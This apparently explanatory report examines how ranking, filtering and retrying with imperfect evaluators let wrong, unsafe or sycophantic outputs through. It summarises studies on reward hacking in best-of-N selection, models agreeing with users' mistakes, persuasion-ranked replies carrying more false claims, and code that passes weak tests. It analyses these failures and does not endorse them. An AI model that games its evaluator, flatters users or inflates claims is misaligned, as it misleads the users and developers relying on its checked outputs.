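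In small pools, the most important factor is how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. With two candidates, the evaluator's choice affects accuracy only if exactly one is correct. If it chooses correctly in more than half of such cases, two candidates are better than one. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are correct and the evaluator picks the correct one from a mixed pair 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy then rises from 60 to about 70 per cent.

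In large pools, the winner comes from the upper tail of the scores, and the spread within each group becomes decisive. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of N scores from a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). The second term keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread eventually produces the highest score even if its mean is lower. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two groups' highest scores draw level at about

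N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the two spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent.

The turning point is very sensitive to the spread of scores in each group. Suppose accurate reports score 7 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and overclaiming reports score 6 on average. If the overclaiming reports have a standard deviation of 1.5, the two groups' top scores become equal at about seven candidates. If it is 1.25, this takes about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small pools, and it ignores how common each kind of report is. When overclaiming reports are rare, they need a larger pool to catch up.

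Yano and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics and programming problems. They had a language model generate 10,000 answers to each problem and scored them with several highly rated reward models. In 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but incorrect answers had a larger spread, so the normal approximation predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as the number of candidates grows. Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising, from 33.5 per cent with 32 candidates to 39.5 per cent with 8,192 for one reward model. It also rose over that range for the three others with published figures.

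Several things could reconcile these results. For many problems, the turning point may lie beyond 8,192 candidates, and gains on some problems can outweigh losses on others. Normal curves also often failed to fit the real scores. Among the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing a reversal, accuracy with the same evaluator fell from 15.7 to 4.9 per cent. Because they selected these problems for their reversals, the drop shows how large the losses can be but is weak evidence of how often they occur.

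Differences between the evaluators probably explain part of the contrast with Yu and colleagues' results. Their reward models included two with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, while the four in the rising results had between 1.7 and 8 billion. But the two studies also used different generating models and mixes of problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evaluator.

### An imperfect evaluator that still helped

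A robotics experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that ranking with a faulty score can be worthwhile on average. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked the actions of a simulated robot arm. A model used camera images and written instructions to propose up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time. An evaluator simulated each sequence a few steps ahead, scored it for safety and progress on the task, and chose the highest-scoring one. The tasks included moving objects without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand.

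Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the evaluator's simulation while leaving the robot's environment unchanged. In one version, the predicted positions of objects had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In a second, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third, too strongly. This let the researchers compare each faulty evaluator with an accurate one.

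Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, ranking helped:

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty evaluators | 75 candidates, accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, ranking with the faulty evaluators achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. The version with errors in the predicted positions raised safe completion by only 0.7 points over no ranking, so most of the average gain came from the other two versions.

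In some tasks, results got worse as the pool grew. In one of the hardest groups of tasks, which involved human safety, the over-responsive simulation led to safe completion in 82 per cent of runs with 30 candidates but 70 per cent with 75. The drop was similar when the researchers used 18 runs per task instead of ten. In a task where the robot had to hand over a can, errors in the predicted positions reduced completion from five runs in ten with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples after seeing the results. With 60 tasks, three kinds of error and six pool sizes, a few large drops in sets of ten runs would occur by chance, so the combined figures are a better guide to the usual effect.

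The researchers also counted individual decisions in which the evaluator predicted no violation but the chosen action broke a safety rule. As the number of candidates increased, these cases rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive simulation and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one, which shows how they could become more common even while the average improved. Filtering out every action predicted to be unsafe before choosing would not have removed these actions, because the evaluator had predicted they were safe. The rise resembles the example of the overclaiming drafts, in which the evaluator caught nine in ten and the ones it missed were chosen more often as the pool grew.

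The scores also became misleading as forecasts. When there were 75 candidates and the predicted positions contained errors, the chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190 but scored 0.020 in the accurate simulation. An engineer who relied on the predicted score would have badly overestimated the robot's performance, although on average the robot did no worse than without ranking.

### What the score has to get right

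An evaluator's accuracy on typical outputs doesn't reliably predict how well it will perform in a ranking. Khalaf and colleagues showed this with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. In one version of the experiment, their proxy score matched true quality exactly for 95 per cent of the responses, but in the top 5 per cent a higher score meant lower quality. With 50 candidates, there is a 92 per cent chance that the winner comes from that top 5 per cent. From about 50 candidates upward, a softer rule that sometimes chose a lower-scoring candidate gave results about 10 per cent better than always taking the highest. A developer who plans to rank 50 candidates should therefore check the winners of pools of that size rather than a random sample of outputs.

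The errors that matter most put a bad output at the top. An evaluator that scores every output slightly inaccurately will mainly inflate the winner's score. An evaluator that usually marks down overclaiming reports but occasionally rates one as outstanding is more dangerous in a large pool, even if it judges more pairs of reports correctly. Giving the evaluator evidence, such as the test logs in the progress-report example, can reduce such errors.

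These rare errors matter more when there are more candidates. A score that correctly separates most good outputs from bad ones can be useful for choosing among four candidates but harmful for choosing among a thousand. If misleading outputs score higher on average as well as at the top, as they may when the score rewards persuasiveness, ranking makes the result worse even with only two candidates.

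## Ranking by approval or persuasiveness and its effect on accuracy

Some evaluators score an output by how much people like it or how far it changes their minds. Neither score measures accuracy, but ranking by them doesn't necessarily favour false claims, because true claims may be easier to defend and people who know a subject can reject false ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the audience, or a model trained on its reactions, can tell true claims from false ones.

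Many audiences cannot reliably tell true answers from false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models argued equally persuasively for true and false answers when the listener had little confidence in either. False answers did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but only about 12 per cent of participants' first answers were both confident and correct. Participants gave 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong.

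### Choosing the most persuasive reply at each turn

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested ranking by persuasiveness in three experiments, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. About 42,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part, some more than once, so the total participant count was 76,977.

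Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. In the first experiment, GPT-4o moved opinion by about nine points, and roughly 40 per cent of that effect remained a month later.

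To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81 per cent scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers.

The first experiment also supplied 56,283 conversations for training a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how persuasive a conversation would be from what had been said so far. In some conversations in the later experiments, the generating model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness. Other participants were randomly assigned to talk to the same models without ranking. The models had the same kinds of instructions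 in both groups, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of selection.

Ranking raised the persuasive effect of two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, by 2.32 points from a starting level of 7.3. It made the smaller model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.31 to 3.13).

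Ranking also added 1.15 claims to the average conversation. Suppose a conversation without ranking contains five claims, four of them accurate. If ranking raises the total to 6.15 and lowers the accurate share from 80 to 77.8 per cent, the conversation contains about 4.8 accurate claims and 1.4 inaccurate ones. A small drop in the percentage can therefore mean about a third more inaccurate claims, as well as more accurate ones.

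### Selection compared with fine-tuning and prompting

Hackenburg and colleagues measured other ways of making a model more persuasive, including *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Change | Models | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
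|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 12 replies per turn | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Ranking 12 replies per turn | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08* | −1.20* |
| Ranking 20 replies per turn | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +0.80 | −0.30* |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

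Ranking had much less effect on the commercial models than on the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, giving the reward model less to choose between. The researchers may also have underestimated how much effect ranking can have, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, and mixing strategies would produce more varied candidates. The 20-candidate experiment makes an average accuracy loss of much more than one point unlikely for the models it covered. The 12-candidate experiment is less informative, since its confidence interval extends to a loss of about three points.

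Fine-tuning had the opposite effect to ranking. Llama models trained to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations became more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. The training set left out conversations by the least persuasive models, most of them small, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating stronger ones.

Instructions made a larger difference to accuracy than ranking did. The researchers told each model to use one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to present facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive across the experiments than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer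 than ten.

In the paper, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, compared with 16 per cent on average. These conversations differed from the rest in their models and instructions as well as in whether ranking was used, so the 14-percentage-point gap does not isolate the effect of selection.

### Why persuasive replies were less accurate

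The reward model had no information about which claims were true. Ranking by its score could have lowered accuracy because false claims are more persuasive, or because persuasive replies contain more claims of every kind, including doubtful ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. They told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the instruction to use facts and evidence, this lowered the share of accurate claims by another 2.51 points but did not make the model more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. These comparisons of averages cannot rule out that individual false claims made particular replies more persuasive. But they suggest that an evaluator that favours replies packed with information can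 increase the number of falsehoods without favouring falsehood itself, if the generating model makes more mistakes when it writes such replies.

Many of the calls in these experiments were themselves intended to mislead, because the instructions told the models to persuade and to hide that purpose. One strategy asked for a story about someone the model had recently "spoken to" online, which invited the model to make one up. Much of the inaccuracy therefore came from the calls themselves, and only the difference between ranked and unranked conversations can be attributed to selection. The participants also rated policies, not facts, so the experiments do not show how many of the false claims they came to believe. Nor do they show whether ranking by persuasiveness would have the same effect on replies from a model asked only to be helpful.

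### Ranking by predicted approval

Most reward models predict approval rather than persuasiveness. People who rate AI answers may approve of those that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied this risk in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their mistakes.

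"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the data Anthropic used to train reward models. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and such a match was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer. A reward model trained on these choices could therefore favour either the truthful answer or the one that agrees with the user when the user is wrong.

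Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude 1.3 write 32 answers to each prompt. In some prompts the user suggested an answer to a factual question, and in others the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The researchers then ranked between 1 and 32 of the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For comparison, they ranked the answers again with the same model after adding a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

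As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became less likely to follow the user's mistakes on both kinds of prompt. Ranking therefore improved on a single unranked answer, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether selection itself misleads. But answers selected with the original reward model were still more sycophantic than those selected after a request for truth was added, so ranking could have helped more.

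Anthropic got mixed results when it trained Claude 2 with this reward model instead of using it to rank finished answers. During training, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' wrong attributions of poems. The same score can therefore reduce a fault when used for ranking and increase it when used for training, although the two tests also started from different models.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and told a model to agree with users who stated them. A reward model then ranked up to 4,096 answers to each. Ranking again reduced sycophancy, but for the most difficult misconceptions the top-ranked answer still agreed with the user about 75 per cent of the time. An evaluator that always chose a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25 per cent. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored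 a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model would score especially convincing falsehoods above truthful answers. For each misconception, they ranked 4,096 sycophantic answers by how convincing they were and compared the top one with truthful answers written separately. The sycophantic answer outscored a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure overstates how much the reward model favours agreement, because the correction gave no explanation and may have scored badly for being unhelpful. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but won 45 per cent of the time on the most difficult misconceptions.

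Human raters had similar trouble. They generally chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters could not look anything up. Nor did they hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to be agreed with cannot explain their mistakes. More such ratings would not necessarily produce a reward model that scores true responses above false ones.

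These results come from one 2023 reward model and cover only some forms of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes newer tests, including one that measures how excessively models validate the way users want to see themselves. An evaluator that penalises factual errors might still favour such flattery.

### One selected adviser or two opposing ones

Ranking by persuasiveness can also make an audience more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In some tests, two language models with access to the story debated, each defending a different answer. In others, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and software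 marked the quotations that matched the text.

The researchers made the models more persuasive by ranking their arguments. Each model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and an evaluator without access to the story picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. Stronger selection made judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised them.

Some arithmetic explains how a single adviser can become more persuasive while the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts a share *c* of the correct answers the adviser defends and a share *w* of the wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is

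1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2.

Suppose the judge accepts 70 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. If ranking raises these figures to 80 and 70 per cent, the adviser persuades the judge more often in both cases, but accuracy falls to 55 per cent. If the adviser always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing. In the experiments, ranking helped advisers who defended wrong answers more than those who defended correct ones. With the best of 16 arguments, a language-model judge reached only 54 per cent accuracy, which means it accepted correct answers 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

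Ranking strengthens both sides of a debate, but accuracy depends only on how much better the correct side argues. Khan and colleagues measured this gap in a tournament of 20 debaters, using a chess-style rating system. In this system, the correct side has a 64 per cent chance of winning with a 100-point lead and a 76 per cent chance with a 200-point lead. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer.

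A likely reason is that the story contains more good evidence for the correct answer, so a larger pool of arguments for that answer is more likely to include a very strong one. A model defending the correct answer can also respond to a misleading quotation by quoting the lines its opponent left out. A judge with a single adviser can ask questions, but only the adviser can answer them, so nobody else can supply the missing lines.

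With the strongest debaters, model judges were 76 per cent accurate and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without any help. Human judges with a single adviser still reached 78 per cent, so people were much harder to mislead than the model judges.

The researchers assigned some models to defend wrong answers, so some of these calls were also meant to mislead. But the assignments stayed the same as the number of candidates changed, so selection caused the opposite trends in accuracy. Debate may help less when the evidence is not in a single text that both sides can quote. Someone who sees only a pipeline's winning output, like the manager with one progress report, is closer to the judge with a single adviser. The participants in the political experiments were in the same position, since each heard only the model's side.

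## Filtering and retrying: how errors that pass the check reach the user

Filtering and retrying use a check that accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, whereas ranking compares candidates with one another and always picks one. The user receives only outputs that passed the check. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining automatic evaluators, explains that pipelines using repeated sampling usually rely on language models or reward models to judge the samples, because human experts take too much time and money. These evaluators accept some wrong outputs, which then reach the user with the assurance that they passed a check.

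### Retrying until an output passes

Suppose a pipeline asks a model to fix a bug and then runs the project's tests. On each attempt, the model has a 5 per cent chance of producing a correct fix that passes and a 3 per cent chance of producing a faulty fix that passes because no test covers the fault. The other 92 per cent of attempts fail the tests, and after each failure the pipeline asks again, up to K attempts in total.

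Let a be the chance per attempt of a correct output that passes and b the chance of a wrong output that passes. The pipeline makes attempt k only if the previous k − 1 attempts all failed, and that attempt then has a chance b of ending the search with a wrong output. Adding these chances over K attempts gives the probability that the user ends up with a wrong accepted output:

[b/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴷ].

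The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which here is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. The second is the chance that at least one output passes within K attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correct fix accepted | Faulty fix accepted | No fix accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 35.4% | 21.2% | 43.4% |
| 50 | 61.5% | 36.9% | 1.5% |

Allowing more attempts makes both accepted fixes and faulty accepted fixes far more common, although the share of accepted fixes that are faulty stays at 37.5 per cent. A developer who usually gets no fix, and knows it, when the limit is one attempt will almost always get one when the limit is fifty. For 37 per cent of bugs, though, she will then get a faulty fix with a test report that shows no failures.

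The check still greatly reduces the share of faulty fixes. If the tests never reject a correct fix, 95 per cent of the model's raw outputs are faulty, compared with 37.5 per cent of the fixes that reach the developer. However, running the tests would expose nearly all the faults in the raw outputs, but none of the faults that reach her. If she knows how often fixes that pass are faulty, she can treat each one as a draft that needs review, rather than take a clean test report to mean that the bug is gone.

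She is unlikely to know this, because the pipeline's logs show that 8 per cent of attempts pass but not how many of those are faulty. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of accepted fixes with a better method than the tests. *FUSE* points out that developers often have no verified answers for a given query.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also derives the formula for a pipeline that first generates all N candidates, then filters them and returns a random one that passed. In the proof, the candidates arrive in random order, so the first to pass is equally likely to be any of the passing ones. Filtering with a random choice therefore gives the same result as retrying up to N times. In both cases, accuracy cannot exceed a/(a + b), which is 62.5 per cent in the example, and only a better model or a better check can raise that limit.

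A check can also reject correct outputs. If the checker never accepts an error, as with software that verifies formal proofs, this only increases the number of attempts needed. If the checker sometimes accepts errors, it also increases the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct fixes, a would fall to 2.5 per cent, and 55 per cent of the accepted fixes would be faulty.

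### Why hard tasks yield more false acceptances

The share of wrong outputs stays constant across attempts only if all the tasks are equally difficult. In practice, a model gets most easy tasks past the check within an attempt or two. The tasks that remain are mostly hard, and the model produces fewer correct outputs on hard tasks, so wrong outputs make up a larger share of those that pass.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, built a simple model of this process. They based its figures on how Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, performed on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They classed 58 per cent of the tasks as easy and 42 per cent as hard. The language model wrote a correct program in 87 per cent of attempts on easy tasks and 13 per cent of attempts on hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter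 of the wrong ones.

On an easy task, these figures imply that about 4 per cent of accepted programs are wrong. On a hard task, 63 per cent are. The mixture of tasks therefore changes quickly as the attempts go on:

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still without an accepted program | Wrong programs among those accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
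| 4 | 99.5% | 62% |

The number of attempts is informative because it indicates how hard the task was, not because the model gets worse at any task between the first attempt and the fourth. A user who learned that a program had passed on the fourth attempt would have good reason to distrust it, but a pipeline that shows only the accepted program hides the number of attempts.

Even if computing cost nothing, a developer should limit the number of attempts, and can use the same figures to set that limit. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt yields about 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones that pass. The second adds 8.5 correct and 6.1 wrong, and the third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much,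 the developer would do better not to use this model with these tests at all.

### Programs that pass the tests but contain bugs

Stroebl and colleagues also measured false acceptances directly. HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP, come with a few tests for each task, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough hidden tests for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the pipeline's check and the hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

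Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For many weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Even unlimited retries could not bring these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because retrying cannot raise a model's accuracy above that share.

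Stroebl and colleagues then worked out the best limit on attempts for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, counting a correct program as a gain of one and varying the penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. With low penalties, it varied more between models. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama models, for which the best limit could be much higher. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for this difference.

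The faults were often ordinary. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list. In both cases, a correct program would have produced the same test report as the faulty one.

The check selected programs for passing particular tests, not for looking trustworthy. Across all the models, the faulty programs were less likely than the correct ones to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length. A careful reader might therefore have had some warning, though untidiness would be weak evidence of a bug in any single program.

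The models in this experiment are now far behind the best ones, and the tasks were short, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current systems. Much of the effect came from 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, on which more than a tenth of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found a similar concentration in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. On most problems no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few problems, many did. A test suite's average error rate can therefore hide tasks on which passing is very weak evidence that a program is correct.

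Iyengar also found that wrong programs by stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and the tests accept their wrong programs at Iyengar's two rates. In 1,000 attempts, the weak model produces 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12 per cent of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model produces 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so only 3 per cent are wrong.

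A better model thus makes a passing result more trustworthy overall, even though the same tests catch a smaller proportion of its mistakes. A likely reason is that a strong model's failures tend to be near misses that go wrong only in unusual cases. For reward models, part of the problem is where developers set the pass mark. Iyengar compared 19 reward models and found that, with a fixed mark, 16 of them passed a larger Llama model's wrong mathematics answers more often than a smaller one's. When he adjusted the mark for each Llama model so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore needs to remeasure the check's error rate, and may need to move the pass mark too.

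### Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

Some checks confirm a final answer without showing that the reasoning behind it is sound. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in models' solutions to mathematics problems. Software compared each final answer with the known one, and people then read the solutions step by step. They counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step, contained a logical or arithmetical error, or showed a misunderstanding of a concept, but they could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

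In one problem, the answer was the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. A model calculated this sum as about 3.318, but the correct value is about 3.847. Both have the whole-number part 3, so the model's answer was still correct.

Another problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed particular values for the quadratic at three points, found an example with a total of 17, and confirmed that it met the condition. It then declared 17 the maximum, which is correct, but it did not prove that a larger total is impossible.

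Wang and colleagues tested general Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. In one set of experiments, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and selected among them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, more of the selected solutions generally had the correct answer, and more had both the correct answer and sound reasoning. But the gap between these two rates persisted, so a correct answer was still not a reliable sign of sound reasoning.

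The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty, as false acceptances did in programming. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, this share was higher for the general models than for the specialised ones, even when the general model was much larger. Some of this difference reflects how fully the models wrote out their reasoning. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B listed the steps it would take, carried out none of them, and stated the correct answer. The readers counted this as flawed because nothing the model wrote justified the answer, though the omission does not prove the model guessed.

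The problem was worst when the researchers counted a question as solved if any sampled solution had the correct answer. Luck partly explains this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23 per cent of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a larger pool is more likely to include a poor argument that ends at the right number, and a check that compares only final answers accepts it.

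A correct number reached by invalid reasoning does no harm to people who need only the number, but a student who learns the method from the solution, or an engineer who applies the same derivation to a new case, may come to believe that the argument is sound. In 2025, having a model check the reasoning did not reliably prevent this. Wang and colleagues tested models on 453 solutions that people had already assessed, and neither the open models nor GPT-4o reliably identified the flawed ones. The study did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering, so newer systems may be better at both solving the problems and checking the solutions.

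### Judges that share blind spots

If one model is an unreliable judge, a developer might ask several and accept an output only when most of them approve. This works well if the judges make mistakes on different outputs, but if they tend to accept the same wrong outputs, a majority vote can be less reliable than a single judge.

Iyengar studied this with published data in which eight language models had judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If eight judges with that error rate made independent mistakes, six or more would accept the same wrong answer only about 15 per cent of the time.

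A majority vote makes the view most judges already hold more likely to prevail, even when it is wrong. Suppose the pipeline sends an output to a randomly chosen judge nine times and accepts it if at least five verdicts are favourable. A wrong answer that each judge has a 25 per cent chance of accepting passes about 5 per cent of the time, while one that each judge has a 75 per cent chance of accepting passes about 95 per cent of the time.

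Extra verdicts also make correct answers that most judges accept more likely to pass. Iyengar proves that, for a given task, extra verdicts make accepted answers less reliable in the long run exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent (a factor of 1.05) and that of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent (a factor of 1.03). If the same factors applied to the bug-fixing example, the share of accepted fixes that are faulty would rise from 37.5 to 38 per cent.

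Using nine verdicts instead of one made accepted answers less reliable on 61 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, but average reliability over all problems hardly changed. The pipeline's measured accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The main drawback on MATH-500 was therefore that each answer required eight extra calls for no benefit.

The vote did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine verdicts, the pipeline accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 per cent more correct ones. With 64 candidates per question, its accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points. The same judges can therefore share more blind spots in one subject than in another. A developer cannot tell how many they share from how often they agree, because they would also agree if they were all right.

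### Filtering before ranking

In the pipelines so far, the user receives either the first output that passes the check or a random one that passes. Many pipelines instead return the passing output with the highest score. Generating more candidates can then raise the share of delivered outputs that are wrong, even on a single task.

Wachi and colleagues divide the problem into two stages. In *contamination*, the filter admits outputs that it should have rejected. In *amplification*, the ranking then selects these outputs more often than a random choice would. In their study, a failure is an unsafe response that passes the filter and ranks first.

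How far a larger pool increases such failures depends on the highest scores in each group. Choose some score t. Let A(t) be the probability that a single output is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe output that passes. In a pool of N candidates, the pipeline certainly returns an unsafe output if at least one admitted unsafe candidate scores above t and no admitted safe candidate does. The probability of this is

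(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ,

so the true failure rate is at least this high for any t. If no safe output ever scores above t and 1 per cent of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and do score above it, the pipeline fails at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 candidates and 99 per cent with 500.

The general theorem allows the score t to rise as the pool grows. Failure becomes almost certain if t can rise so that admitted safe outputs become increasingly unlikely to reach it, while the number of admitted unsafe outputs above it keeps growing. In symbols, N × A(t) must approach zero while N × B(t) grows without limit. When this condition holds, a stricter but still imperfect filter only delays the failure. If the filter admitted a tenth as many unsafe outputs at every score, a pool would need ten times as many candidates to contain the same number of them.

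The condition may not hold. If a judge scores outputs out of ten and both safe and unsafe outputs can receive a ten, a very large pool will contain both kinds with that score. A result by Iyengar on top-scored selection implies that, if ties are broken at random, the failure rate then approaches the proportion of unsafe outputs among those that score ten.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation in which 39 per cent of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. Safe outputs that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and unsafe ones 0.2. The ranking score is true quality plus random noise, whose standard deviation is 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so unsafe outputs score lower on average but their scores vary much more.

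When the pipeline returns an output, that output is unsafe 2.3 per cent of the time with one candidate and 99.96 per cent of the time with 8,192. The average true quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 safe outputs pass the check, and the best of them scores about 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe outputs pass, but the best of them scores about 2.6. As with the correct and incorrect answers discussed earlier, the top-scoring output comes from the group with the wider spread, even though that group is much smaller.

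Three further runs showed that a larger pool was harmful only when the filter was imperfect and the score favoured the filter's mistakes. When the pipeline picked at random from the outputs that passed, the failure rate stayed near its starting level for every pool size. When the researchers gave the scores of safe and wrongly admitted outputs the same noise, failures disappeared once the pool reached 32 candidates, because the safe outputs then scored higher on average and were at no disadvantage at the top of the range. When they removed the wrongly admitted outputs, selection had no failures to amplify.

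### A test with language models

The simulation used noise levels chosen to produce the effect, so Wachi and colleagues also tested real models. They collected 714 prompts from sets used to test whether models will comply with harmful requests. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filtered them. A separate classifier judged which of the selected responses were actually unsafe.

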